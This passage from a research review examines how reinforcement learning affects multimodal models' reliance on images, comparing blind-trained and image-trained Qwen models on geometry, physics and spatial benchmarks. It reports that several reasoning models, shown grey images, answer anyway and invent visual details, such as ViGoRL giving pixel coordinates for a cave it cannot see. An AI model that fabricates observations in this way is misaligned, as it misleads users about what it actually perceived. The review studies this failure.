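| MathVista | 65.5 | 64.8 | 70.0 | 33.4 |
| We-Math | 66.1 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 40.9 |
| MathVerse | 66.5 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on blank images before training, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Across four benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 50.9% with images and 29.2% without them before training, and 53.5% and 30.7% after. It kept 57% of its accuracy without images both times. The 3B model kept 60% before training and 58% after. These ratios include lucky guesses, but the guessing rate is the same before and after training, and the ratios give no sign that training made the models less dependent on images.

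Part of the small gain remained on blank images, about 1.5 of 2.6 points for the 7B model and 2.3 of 5.0 for the 3B model. Training probably improved some skill that works on text alone. It also improved answers to questions that need the picture, so the overall balance hardly changed.

The size of the drop depends heavily on how much information the question text contains. MathVerse has versions of its problems with progressively less information in the text. When the images were replaced with blank ones, the trained 7B model lost 7.5 points on the most text-heavy version and between 20 and 25 on the other three. The untrained model showed nearly the same pattern, losing 4.3 points on the text-heavy version and 21 to 26 on the rest.

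In one case, the score was higher with blank images. The untrained 3B model scored 18.9% on MathVision, a set of competition problems, compared with 18.2% with real images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the images distracted a weak model, but noise could also explain a difference of 0.7 points.

### What might explain the conflict

All three groups trained with EasyR1, using the same learning rate and five responses per question. The remaining differences are in the training data, the amount of training and the evaluation.

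ViRL39K is a broad collection, and many of its questions can be solved from the text, so a model trained on it might pick up more text-only skill than one trained on geometry diagrams. As a partial check, Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on ViRL39K alone for 30 steps and tested it on 4,239 held-out questions from the same collection. It scored 54.8% with images and at least 20 points less without them. In another run, two thirds of the training questions came from ViRL39K and the rest used coordinate plots. That model scored 69.6% on MathVista with images and 36.7% without them, compared with 68.2% and 36.6% before training.

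But these runs were short. The model saw at most 7,200 questions in 30 steps, counting repeats, whereas Gao and colleagues made three passes over their training set, or about 117,000 questions. Gao and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, while the other two groups kept it. Longer training without this penalty could build up text-only habits that a short run does not. None of the three groups tested that combination with a baseline.

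Prompts and grading also differ between groups. The same untrained 7B model, with images, scored 41.8% on We-Math when Gao's group tested it and 63.7% when Zhang's group did. On MathVista, it scored 55.9% for Gao's group, and 67.0% and 68.2% for the other two. Gao's group asked for reasoning between special markers and a boxed answer, sampled at a high temperature (which makes the output more random), and averaged eight runs. Some of the 19-point gain they credit to training may come from the model adapting to these conditions. This possibility weakens the comparison between the trained model without images and the untrained model with them.

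Grading alone can't account for the blind scores, though, because a lenient grader would raise the scores with images too. With patches covered, the untrained model scored only 8.0%, far below the 25% that guessing would give if it had seen four answer options for each geometry problem. With such options, a blind score of 34.1% would be unremarkable.

Another possible explanation is overlap between training and test questions. Ye and colleagues used a decontaminated copy of ViRL39K, which normally means that questions also found in test sets were removed. Gao and colleagues mention no such step. If their training data included benchmark questions, three passes might have let the model recall answers from the wording, which would be consistent with the bar chart transcript. But recall should also have raised the scores with images, and on Geometry3K those rose by only 6.4 points.

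An error in the image-removal code would explain the near-equal scores more simply, but it would not easily explain the transcripts in which the model plainly works without a figure. In one, the model rejects its own answer of 12.5 because no option matches. The conflict is therefore unresolved. Two groups with untrained baselines agree with each other, so it is unsafe to treat a loss of only four points as typical of models trained by RLVR. The result may still be correct for one long run on one text-heavy collection.

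### Giving the model a way to decline

Unlike many mathematics problems, which repeat their diagrams in words, questions about where objects are in a photograph usually don't describe the image. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks of spatial reasoning. Eight of the models are public reasoning models that different developers built with reinforcement learning from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes them easier to compare.

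With real images, seven of the eight models scored below the ancestor. The researchers then replaced every image with a uniform grey one of the same size. In a further test, No-Image++, they kept the grey images and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was the correct answer to every question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 13 benchmarks. Blind retention is calculated from these averages and the chance level of 38.8%.

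| Model | Real images | Grey images | Blind retention | No-Image++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 62.7 | 38.6 | −0.01 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told to reason first | 59.7 | 37.5 | −0.07 | 43.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 41.3 | 0.11 | 47.7 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 42.5 | 0.15 | 36.0 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 43.2 | 0.20 | 31.0 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 0.23 | 25.3 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 41.9 | 0.14 | 11.4 |
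| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 28.1 | −1.33 | 11.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 41.2 | 0.12 | 7.3 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 44.2 | 0.23 | 5.6 |

On spatial questions with grey images, the ancestor scored at chance and seven of the reasoning models scored 2 to 6 points higher. Vision-G1, the only reasoning model to beat the ancestor with real images, also had the highest score on grey ones. Kancheti and colleagues take this as a sign that its lead comes partly from clues in the questions. Even so, the seven models lost 77% to 89% of their above-chance accuracy without the real images.

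The few points above chance may not come from better guessing either. The ancestor readily answers that it can't tell when given that option. If it also declined to answer some questions in the plain grey-image test, those replies counted as wrong and lowered its score to chance. A model with the same knowledge that always picks an option would then score higher.

The difference is much larger on No-Image++, where the ancestor chose "Cannot determine" 76% of the time and GThinker chose it 6% of the time. One question asks where a cave is in relation to some trees. Given a grey rectangle instead of the image, ViGoRL wrote that the cave entrance was at the bottom of the image, gave pixel coordinates for it, and answered "below". Readers could easily mistake such coordinates for proof that the model located something.

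Much of that difference comes from the instruction to reason first, with no change in training. When Kancheti and colleagues asked the ancestor to write out its thinking before answering, its No-Image++ score fell from 76% to 43%. The same change of prompt lowered the score of InternVL3-8B, from another model family, by 17.5 points and that of LLaVA-v1.6 by 52.8. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning itself causes the failure, which seems right for the prompt effect. But the prompt alone can't explain the spread among models with the same ancestor. Compared with the ancestor under the reasoning prompt, VL-Rethinker did slightly better and the other seven did worse, some by more than 30 points.

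Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the rest. When every training question has a correct answer among its options, declining never earns a reward, so a model that always answers will do better. The experiment can't isolate this effect because the developers used different data and prompts, and training for this class of models also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Imitating solutions that always reach an answer could also teach a model never to decline. A low No-Image++ score also doesn't mean that a model ignores real images. GThinker almost never declined, yet it scored 62.5% with real images, level with the ancestor.

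### Newer models

More recent models also get some answers right without images, in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash were tested without images on a set of 3D tasks about objects built from coloured blocks. They answered 3 to every question about the number of visible floors, and were right 43% of the time. On a task about connected colours they answered 0 every time and scored 51%. Their accuracy dropped substantially on several other tasks.

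A change of answer format can let a model score perfectly without the image. When a question about an object's volume came with five options and the correct one was always in the middle, Gemma4-31B chose the middle option every time and got 100% without images. It didn't need to learn anything about the benchmark to do this, because the middle of a range is a sensible guess when there is nothing else to go on. Giving the most common answer to every question would average 36.7% over the thirteen tasks in that set. With images, Gemini-3-Flash, the best of 16 models, averaged 51.5% and people averaged 70.0%, so a fixed reply could earn a fair part of the best model's score.

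The mirage study by Asadi and colleagues measured how readily frontier models answer when nobody tells them that the image is missing, while No-Image++ measures whether models decline to answer when given that option. Instructions affected the results in both studies. In the mirage study, common benchmark prompts led models to invent descriptions more often. In No-Image++, asking Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA models to reason first made them less likely to decline.

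These results don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, even though current frontier models go through a great deal of it. Older visual question answering systems answered from the wording of the question long before anyone trained them with RLVR, and the prompt effect also appears in models that are not reasoning models. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could compare their models before and after reinforcement learning because they trained small open models themselves. For frontier models, only the developers have the earlier versions needed for that comparison.

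## Can a model improve at visual questions by training without images?

A model can improve at visual questions by training without images. Three groups have run reinforcement learning on image questions with the images blanked, deleted or mismatched, then tested the models with the real images. On ordinary mathematics and physics questions the models usually improved, sometimes by as much as copies trained with the real images.

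An earlier report, *Magistral* (2025), also found gains on visual questions after training without images. It describes reasoning models built from Mistral's general models, which could already read images, through reinforcement learning on text problems alone. The score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level image questions, rose by 5%, to 70%. On the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question itself inside the picture, the score rose by 12%, to 52.1%. But those training problems were complete, so the models practised solving them and could then apply the practice to images. In blind training, the questions refer to pictures the model doesn't have, and many can't be solved as posed.

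### Set-up

The three experiments differ in ways that affect how far their results can be compared.

| | Starting models | Training questions | In place of the image | Test questions | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B | Geometry3K, MMR1-V0 or CLEVR | blank image or random image | four mathematics benchmarks | one result reported |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | about 8,000 physics problems, or about 22,000 questions from ViRL39K | black image | *SeePhys Pro* and six other benchmarks | one result reported |
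| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B | Geometry3K | grey canvas, no image, or a caption | 601 held-out Geometry3K problems | three at 3B, one at 7B |

Ye's group tested on problems from the same collection they trained on, so their gains may come partly from familiarity with its style. Zhang's group tested on other benchmarks, where scores are harder to improve. The physics problems in *SeePhys Pro* come from the same pool of textbooks and exam papers as Xiang's training set, though no problem appears in both.

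The rewards and algorithms also differ slightly. In the Geometry3K runs, Ye's group rewarded only correct answers, not format. Xiang's group replaced GRPO with a close relative, GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), and sampled four responses per question, while the others sampled five.

### Geometry problems

Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 100 steps with the real diagrams, with no images, with grey canvases, or with captions by the untrained 3B model in place of the diagrams. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds, then gave all the models the same test with the real diagrams. The table gives averages over the three runs.

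| Trained with | Correct out of 601 | Questions gained | Gain in accuracy | Share of the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 105 | | | |
| Real diagrams | 248 | 143 | +0.238 | 1 |
| Captions | 208 | 103 | +0.171 | 0.72 |
| No image | 187 | 82 | +0.137 | 0.57 |
| Grey canvases | 180 | 75 | +0.125 | 0.52 |

In the last two rows, the final column is the blind share. Ordinary training added 248 − 105 = 143 correct answers and training on grey canvases added 180 − 105 = 75, so the blind share is 75/143, or 0.52. Training without the diagrams therefore produced about half of the improvement, and the diagrams account for the other 68 correct answers.

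The captions in the caption run came from the diagrams, so the run wasn't blind. Its result was between those of the blind and ordinary runs, as one would expect if the captions included some of the facts in the diagrams.

Every run with real diagrams beat every run in the other three conditions, so the diagrams' contribution does not depend on a single run. The blind share is less precise than its two decimal places imply, because gains varied between seeds. They ranged from 0.106 to 0.136 for grey-canvas training and from 0.223 to 0.248 for ordinary training. A single run of each kind could have given a blind share anywhere from 0.43 to 0.61.

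The blind-trained models still needed the diagrams at test. Without them, those trained on grey canvases got only 10% of the problems right.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar blind share on different test questions. They trained for 15 passes on the 2,100 training problems in Geometry3K and measured accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. In another run, they kept the diagram and removed the question text. The last column shows each run's average gain divided by that of ordinary training. This ratio is a blind share only for the runs with blank or random images.

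| 3B model, trained with | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | 18.19 | 34.82 | 51.40 | 54.48 | 39.72 | |
| Real images | 22.73 | 37.72 | 58.40 | 60.11 | 44.74 | 1 |
| Blank images | 20.95 | 35.10 | 56.40 | 56.55 | 42.25 | 0.50 |
| Random images | 20.86 | 35.76 | 58.00 | 55.17 | 42.45 | 0.54 |
| Text removed | 19.97 | 35.53 | 58.50 | 55.34 | 42.34 | 0.52 |

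| 7B model, trained with | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | 27.70 | 45.20 | 67.00 | 63.68 | 50.89 | |
| Real images | 28.13 | 47.56 | 70.00 | 68.39 | 53.52 | 1 |
| Blank images | 28.39 | 48.86 | 68.50 | 66.84 | 53.15 | 0.86 |
| Random images | 27.27 | 49.90 | 71.40 | 68.33 | 54.23 | 1.27 |
| Text removed | 26.81 | 49.39 | 70.10 | 67.76 | 53.51 | 1.00 |

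At 3B, ordinary training scores highest on average, though the run with random images nearly matches it on MathVista. At 7B, that advantage disappears, and the model trained on mismatched images has the highest average.

A lead of 0.7 points is too small to support the claim that random images beat real ones. MathVista has 1,000 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the group reports no repeat runs. The lead also comes from two benchmarks. On We-Math the two runs tied, and on MathVision the random-image model ended with a lower score than it started with.

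All three altered runs beat ordinary training on MathVerse, by 1.3 to 2.3 points. But they were all compared with the same ordinary run, so an unusually low MathVerse score for that run would make all three look better. The safer reading is that, at 7B, nobody could tell from these scores which model had trained with the right pictures.

The run with the text removed is harder to interpret. Since many geometry diagrams contain most of the problem, Zhang's group expected this model to see more solvable problems in training than the blind models. It improved no more than they did, which the group took as a sign that the training makes poor use of visual information. But where the diagram didn't mark what to solve for, the model had to guess the question as well as the answer, so those problems were poorly suited to teaching it to read diagrams.

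### Other training sets

Geometry3K is small and narrow, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMR1-V0, which has 7,000 visual mathematics problems of various types, and CLEVR, an older set of questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the same four benchmarks.

| Training set | Model | Gain with real images | Gain with blank images | Blind share |
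|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 3B | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Geometry3K | 7B | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| MMR1-V0 | 3B | 8.5 | 7.1 | 0.83 |
| MMR1-V0 | 7B | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| CLEVR | 3B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| CLEVR | 7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.42 |

The MMR1-V0 rows are the most informative because the gains are large enough to compare as ratios. Training with blank images gave the 3B model 83% of the improvement it got from training with real images. That share is much higher than on Geometry3K, so it depends on the training questions as well as the model. The effect also varied by benchmark. After training on MMR1-V0 with blank images, the 7B model scored 73.5% on MathVista, the best of any run and 2.7 points above the same model trained with real images. On MathVision it scored 27.6%, level with the untrained model, while the version trained with real images reached 30.0%.

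The ratio of 1.42 for CLEVR means little, because ordinary training on CLEVR barely helped the 7B model with mathematics, and a ratio of two gains of about one point is mostly noise. More surprisingly, the 3B model became 2.5 points better at mathematics by answering questions about coloured shapes that it couldn't see. It can hardly have learned any geometry that way, so some of the gain must come from something more general than the subject of the questions.

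Ye and colleagues report that the 3B model gained 20.4 points from ordinary training on ViRL39K and 14.9 points from training on grey canvases. They tested each model under its own training conditions, so the 14.9 points measure improvement at answering without images. That is different from a blind gain, so the two results don't give a blind share.

Training on Geometry3K with grey canvases instead of images raised accuracy on grey canvases by only 1.4 points, while the same training on ViRL39K raised it by about ten times as much. A model can evidently learn to answer many ViRL39K questions from their text. This makes it easier to believe the surprisingly high text-only scores that Gao and colleagues reported after a long run on ViRL39K, but it doesn't confirm them, because they were for a larger model on different benchmarks.

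### Larger models

In the 7B version of the Geometry3K experiment by Ye and colleagues, the untrained model solved 141 of the 601 test problems, the model trained on real diagrams solved 290, and the model trained on grey canvases solved 257. The blind share is (257 − 141)/(290 − 141) = 116/149, or 0.78.

Each condition had only one run. The published 95% interval, 0.64 to 0.92, accounts for variation between test questions but not between training runs, and results varied across seeds at 3B. Still, the two experiments agree well. Zhang's 7B model with blank images has a share of 0.86 on entirely different test questions, and both groups found a share of about half at 3B.

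They disagree about why the share rises. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more from training with missing images because they produce more correct answers without the image and make better use of those answers. On blank-image Geometry3K problems, their 7B model improved from 9.7% to 14.1% correct, while the 3B model improved from 7.6% to 10.4%. By the earlier formula for mixed groups, with five responses per question, starting success rates of 7.6% and 9.7% give at most 33% and 40% of groups containing both right and wrong answers, so GRPO could have somewhat more to learn from in the larger model.

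Neither group's results fit the explanation neatly. In Zhang's table, the gain from blank images fell from 2.5 points to 2.3 with the larger model, and it rose as a share of the gain from real images because that gain halved. In Ye's experiment, the blind gain grew from 75 questions to 116 while the ordinary gain stayed almost the same. But the larger model had no head start there, since before training it scored slightly lower than the smaller one on grey canvases (8.0% against 9.0%).

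Another possible explanation for Zhang's result is that the 7B model had less to gain on those four benchmarks from this small training set, whatever the images showed. For Ye's result, the larger model may be better at turning a small amount of reward into a general improvement. Two model sizes from one family aren't enough to tell whether these explanations are right.

### Physics problems that depend on the diagram

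Some geometry questions can be answered from their wording, which might explain why training without images improves performance on them. Xiang and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation by training on about 8,000 physics problems that another model had judged to need their images. Then they replaced every training image with a black one.

Their benchmark, *SeePhys Pro*, suits this test because it presents each problem in four versions, from all text (Level 1) to a single picture (Level 4). Annotators redrew every diagram by hand and split it into two layers, one for the structure and one for the labels and quantities, so that they could move each into the picture separately. If training taught a model to read diagrams, its accuracy should rise most at the visual levels, and the gap between Level 1 and Level 4 should shrink.

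Xiang and colleagues measure the shrinkage as gap closure:

closure = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

A value of 1 would mean that the gap had vanished, and a negative value means that it grew. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the results in percentages were:

| | Level 1 (all text) | Level 4 (all image) | Gap | Closure | Level 4 ÷ Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | | 0.65 |
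| Trained with real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | −1.14 | 0.59 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 | −1.26 | 0.62 |

The blind-trained model improved more at both Level 1 and Level 4, with blind shares of 11.0/8.4 = 1.31 and 6.6/4.4 = 1.5. Level 1 has no picture, so a gain there needs no visual skill. The Level 4 result is more surprising because the problems are presented entirely as images, and the model saw only black rectangles during training.

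The lead over ordinary training is modest. A benchmark level has at most 1,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of at least one point, and the group reports no repeat runs. The firmer finding is that ordinary training showed no advantage on problems where it should have had one.

Most of the widening gap between Levels 1 and 4 comes from the model getting better at physics while reading diagrams about as well as before. A model that improved only at physics would solve more problems at every level. If it still lost the same fraction of them on the way from text to picture, the gap in points would grow. The results are close to this pattern. Accuracy at Level 4 was 65% of accuracy at Level 1 before training and about 60% afterwards in both runs. The gap between Levels 2 and 3, where the quantities move into the picture, also did not close steadily. The curves for the two runs stay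 close and cross during training.

The model's low starting point also matters. The high-school students solved more than half the problems at Level 1, and got 49% right in all four versions. A model that starts at 9.9% on plain text has a lot to learn about physics and writing answers, and blind training can give it practice in both. A stronger model, limited mainly by how well it reads diagrams, might benefit less, but nobody has yet published these level-by-level curves for such a model.

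Xiang and colleagues also tested on six other benchmarks. For mathematics, they trained on a subset of ViRL39K chosen in the same way. Blind training often recovered much of the gain from ordinary training, and in several settings matched or exceeded that gain. The physics results were more mixed. Ordinary training was clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B on PhyX and OlympiadBench, and the group suggests that the images helped on visually demanding problems.

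These comparisons use peak gains. The group checked accuracy every five steps and took each run's highest value. This inflates every run's gain, because the highest of many noisy checks tends to be a lucky one, and a model that had learned nothing could show a gain of a point or more. Two runs can still be compared fairly this way if they had the same number of checks, but small peak gains from blind training shouldn't count as evidence of learning.

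### Where training images helped

The clearest benefit of real images on ordinary questions is higher accuracy at 3B. Training with real diagrams produced 68 more correct answers on Geometry3K than training with grey canvases, and real diagrams did better in every seed. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the 3B model's average was also 1.0 to 2.5 points higher with real images on all three training sets.

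At 7B there are signs of a specific visual benefit that doesn't show up in benchmark scores. After the Geometry3K runs, Ye and colleagues used 600 counterfactual pairs to test whether the models could find a named point on a coordinate plot and read its position. Training with real diagrams raised pair accuracy by 3.5 points (interval 1.3 to 5.8), while training with grey canvases raised it by 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. A second set of plots gave nearly the same figures. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap between the two conditions is only about two points and each was run once.

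Images have a very large effect when the model can't learn anything from the text of the training questions. The same group trained a 7B model for 30 steps on questions about plots that it couldn't answer blind. Its accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. The accuracy of a copy trained on grey canvases fell to 38.5%, so the blind share was slightly below zero. Three more seeds gave the same contrast.

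*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) separates errors in perceiving a problem from errors in reasoning about it, and concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, especially when paired with training on text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains from training without images. A model's perception score could rise because it learned through images or because it became more careful in general, and the score alone can't show which.

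Results from supervised fine-tuning contrast most sharply with the geometry results. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on 20,000 questions about positions on a board, with each board shown as an image, and another copy on the same questions with each board written out as text. Both copies scored 100% in the format they were trained on, but the text-trained copy scored 20.8% on boards shown as images.

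Training on images thus made a 79-point difference, although the text contained every fact the questions needed. On geometry, training on captions alone produced 72% of the ordinary gain. The results probably differ because the models lacked different skills. Finding a position on a written board gives no practice in finding it in a picture, and there was little else to learn in that task. Geometry problems also require algebra, theorems and a usable final answer, which a model can practise without the diagram.

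## What does a model learn when it trains without images?

Blind training makes a model better at questions whose images it never saw, so the model must learn something that doesn't depend on those images. It may learn to give answers in a form the grader accepts, pick up patterns in the wording of the questions and their answers, or get practice at solving problems. All three could happen in one run, but only the problem-solving practice is likely to help much with a new kind of question.

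### Better answer formatting

A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the grader can't find its answer. The model can learn to put its answer where the grader looks for it without seeing any images, so blind training could raise scores this way without improving the model's reasoning.

To check whether the gains came from better formatting, Xiang and colleagues counted only those made after the format reward had reached 90%. On MMK12, a set of school mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21.2 points with ordinary training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it gained 9.6 and 3.9 points. If nine in ten answers were already well formed, fixing the rest could add at most about ten points, so formatting can explain at most about half of the MMK12 gains. It could explain the 3.9 points gained on MathVerse with blind training.

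The 3B runs on Geometry3K by Ye and colleagues are also evidence against formatting as the main cause. Before training, the grader could extract an answer from the model's response to 497 of the 601 test questions. On those 497, ordinary training raised accuracy by 20.0 points, training with no image by 10.7 and training on grey canvases by 10.1. The two blind gains were 54% and 51% of the ordinary gain, close to the shares on the whole test.

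About a third of the extra correct answers came from the other 104 questions, where the untrained model had scored zero (44 of 143 after ordinary training and 25 of 75 after grey-canvas training). Some of that gain may be due to formatting, though the model also had to get the answers right.

A model can also learn the format without becoming more accurate. The 7B model that trained on grey canvases instead of coordinate plots learned the format but read real plots no better.

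### How unsolvable questions can still teach

Xiang and colleagues note that even if a question is impossible to answer without its diagram, thousands of such questions share formulas, answer ranges and styles of wording that a model can learn from.

In an invented circuit problem, the text specifies a 12-volt battery and resistors of 2 and 4 ohms, and the task is to find the current through the 4-ohm resistor. Only the diagram shows whether the resistors are in series, which gives 2 amps, or in parallel, which gives 3.

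Suppose a model guesses the layout at random and applies Ohm's law correctly 60% of the time. It gets the right answer 30% of the time, so by the earlier formula about 83% of its groups of five contain both right and wrong answers. Every right answer used Ohm's law correctly, but only 43% of the wrong ones did. GRPO therefore makes correct use of Ohm's law more likely, even though the model never saw the layout.

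Whether the model learns to assume one circuit layout depends on how common each layout is in the dataset. If half the circuits are in series, the reward for assuming series cancels out over many questions. If 70% are in series, the model learns to assume series, which raises its score on similar questions but could mislead it when a diagram shows a parallel circuit. The same reward can therefore teach the model physics that applies to any circuit, along with a bias specific to this dataset.

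According to Zhang and colleagues, training on invented diagrams does little damage because most solutions built on them end in a wrong answer, and training ignores or discourages those solutions.

### Deleting the text as well

To find out what blind-trained models were using, Xiang and colleagues deleted some or all of the training text along with the images, then tested on intact questions. Qwen3-VL-4B still gained about 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12 when a quarter of the text was deleted. When all of it was deleted, the gain was nearly zero on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. The physics results were noisier, but those gains also almost disappeared without any text. This is further evidence that the gains don't come from learning formatting, which a model could presumably practise on an empty question.

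The group concludes that the remaining language is the main source of blind gains, but the experiment can't show how the model uses that language. The model could be exploiting clues in the question or practising on the problem it poses, and both explanations predict that the gain will vanish when the question is removed.

The group also deleted one type of content at a time, such as background, formulas, numbers or answer options, which partly explains the gain. In mathematics, some of the gain visibly came from the answer options, especially for Qwen3-VL-4B, which suggests a real shortcut. In physics, deleting numbers, options or formulas sometimes reduced the gain, but most of these deletions did not remove it. The group infers that the model was using many weak clues at once, but it could equally have been practising physics on problems that were still mostly intact.

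Another control varied the share of black training images from 10% to 90%. If the gains were a side effect of training on solid black images, they should have changed steadily as the share rose. They stayed positive but varied without a clear trend. These were peak gains over the first 200 updates, which are noisy enough to hide a weak trend. Still, if real images were teaching the model much at this stage, it should have done steadily better with more of them.

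### Practice that carries over to pictures

Most of the gain that Ye and colleagues measured on Geometry3K after training without images disappeared when the test had no diagrams, so it didn't come from a pure text shortcut, which would work just as well without them. The 3B model needed the diagram to use what it had learned, just as the model in the circuit example needs the layout before Ohm's law is much help.

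Zhang and colleagues tested for shortcuts differently, by using blank test images. If blind training taught a model to guess from text, that model should beat an ordinarily trained one on this test. The blind-trained model had no clear advantage on their four benchmarks, scoring 25.5% against 26.1% at 3B and 31.5% against 30.7% at 7B. They conclude that it learned general reasoning.

Ordinary training uses the same text and could teach the same shortcuts, which weakens that comparison. The 7B results also look more like a text skill than the Geometry3K results do. The blind-trained model gained 2.3 points whether the test images were real or blank. On MathVerse, its score rose by 3.9 points on the version with the most information in the text and changed by between −0.8 and +1.4 points on the other three.

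If practice is the cause, training on complete text problems should also improve performance on image questions, and it does. *Magistral* reports gains on visual benchmarks, with the largest on science questions that need reasoning in words. In the same report, practice also carried over between subjects, which makes its transfer to images less surprising. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a 24B model's score on a programming benchmark from 22.7% to 38.3%, and training on code alone raised its score on a mathematics competition from 32.2% to 49.7%.

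In *VOLD*, Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025) sought this transfer deliberately, arguing that image problems requiring several steps of reasoning are scarce and hard to produce, while text problems are plentiful. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on text alone, with guidance from a stronger text-only model, Qwen3-8B. The small model first imitated the larger one's written solutions. It then trained with GRPO and an added term in the objective that pulled its responses towards those the larger model would give. It improved on visual benchmarks including MathVista and MMMU-Pro, and it improved significantly more with the guidance than with GRPO alone.

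*Mage-VL* (2026) replaced the usual supervised training on image questions with text-only mathematics and code, followed by reinforcement learning on images. This raised the average score over 24 image benchmarks.

On this view, a blind gain is a legitimate improvement, because a user with a geometry problem benefits from better algebra wherever the model learned it. Presenting the higher score as better vision would be a mistake. Xiang and colleagues are more critical, calling blind gains a failure of the reward to identify where an answer came from. But they attribute most of the gain on their physics benchmark to better choice of physical laws, equation handling and calculation, along with familiarity with common problem templates. All of these except template familiarity are useful physics skills.

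Text-only training can help with some visual tasks more than others. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained Gemma3-12B, which can read images, on text alone. The model improved notably on two visual benchmarks that require reasoning, but little or not at all on one that mainly tests factual knowledge.

Practice may not explain all of the gains. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some gains on visual mathematics may come from changing which answers a model tends to give, without teaching it to use the image. Ye and colleagues cite work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, so training may have brought out an ability those models already had. All three blind-training experiments used Qwen models, so their gains may be partly specific to that family.

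The weak effect of images also appears in supervised training. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that shuffling the images during training on mathematics changed the results only slightly.

### Which visual skills improve

A benchmark score can rise even if some visual skills stay the same, so Ye and colleagues tested their Geometry3K-trained models on three kinds of counterfactual pairs. The first marks a point on a plot and asks for its value. The second names a point, which the model has to find among the others before reading its coordinate. The third asks for a value in a table, using its headers as cues. All tests used the real images. The results table gives pair accuracy for the untrained 3B model and the change in percentage points after training, averaged over three runs.

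| Trained with | Reading a marked value | Locating a named point | Reading a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | 32.0% | 45.5% | 86.7% |
| Real diagrams | +14.3 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Captions | +10.7 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| No image | +10.8 | −1.3 | +2.3 |
| Grey canvases | +13.8 | −2.8 | +2.3 |

The models got much better at reading marked values, and training on grey canvases helped almost as much as training on real diagrams, which is odd because the skill depends on looking at a plot. The vision encoder was frozen, so the language model may have become more careful or better at stating values it could already read. It's unclear from the experiment which happened.

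Accuracy at locating a named point barely changed. After training with real diagrams, the gain was small and statistically within five points of zero. After training on grey canvases, accuracy fell slightly, with an interval from −5.5 to −0.2. A model has little need to practise this skill on Geometry3K, since lengths and angles usually appear next to the lines they describe.

Ordinary training can improve performance on a harder task, where the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". The 3B model started at 24.5% on plots with 20 points. After training on ViRL39K, it reached 33.0% with real images, 31.8% with no images and 31.5% with grey canvases, averaged over two runs. Blind training again produced most of the improvement.

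*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared three families of models before supervised training, after it, and after reinforcement learning. Average benchmark accuracy rose at each stage, but separate scores for vision and text reasoning did not. The vision score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. A model can therefore lose points by getting better at answering from text, even if its vision stays the same.

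Their experiments on the network itself are more informative. After reinforcement learning, the models attended more to vision tokens while reasoning, mainly in the middle and later layers. Freezing either the middle or the later layers during training removed most of the gain. The researchers conclude that training improves the link between a model's visual processing and its reasoning. But all these models trained with real images, so the experiments can't show whether the change required images.

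*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* found that supervised training on text improved perception indirectly, through more reflective reasoning. For example, a model that checks its work may catch a label it misread.

### Losing the ability to locate a point

Longer training with real images made the 3B model worse at locating named points. Ye and colleagues trained it twice on Geometry3K, for 400 steps each time, and tested it during training. Below, "benchmark" means accuracy on Geometry3K and "locating" means pair accuracy on the named-point task. All figures are percentages.

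| Step | Benchmark, run 1 | Locating, run 1 | Benchmark, run 2 | Locating, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
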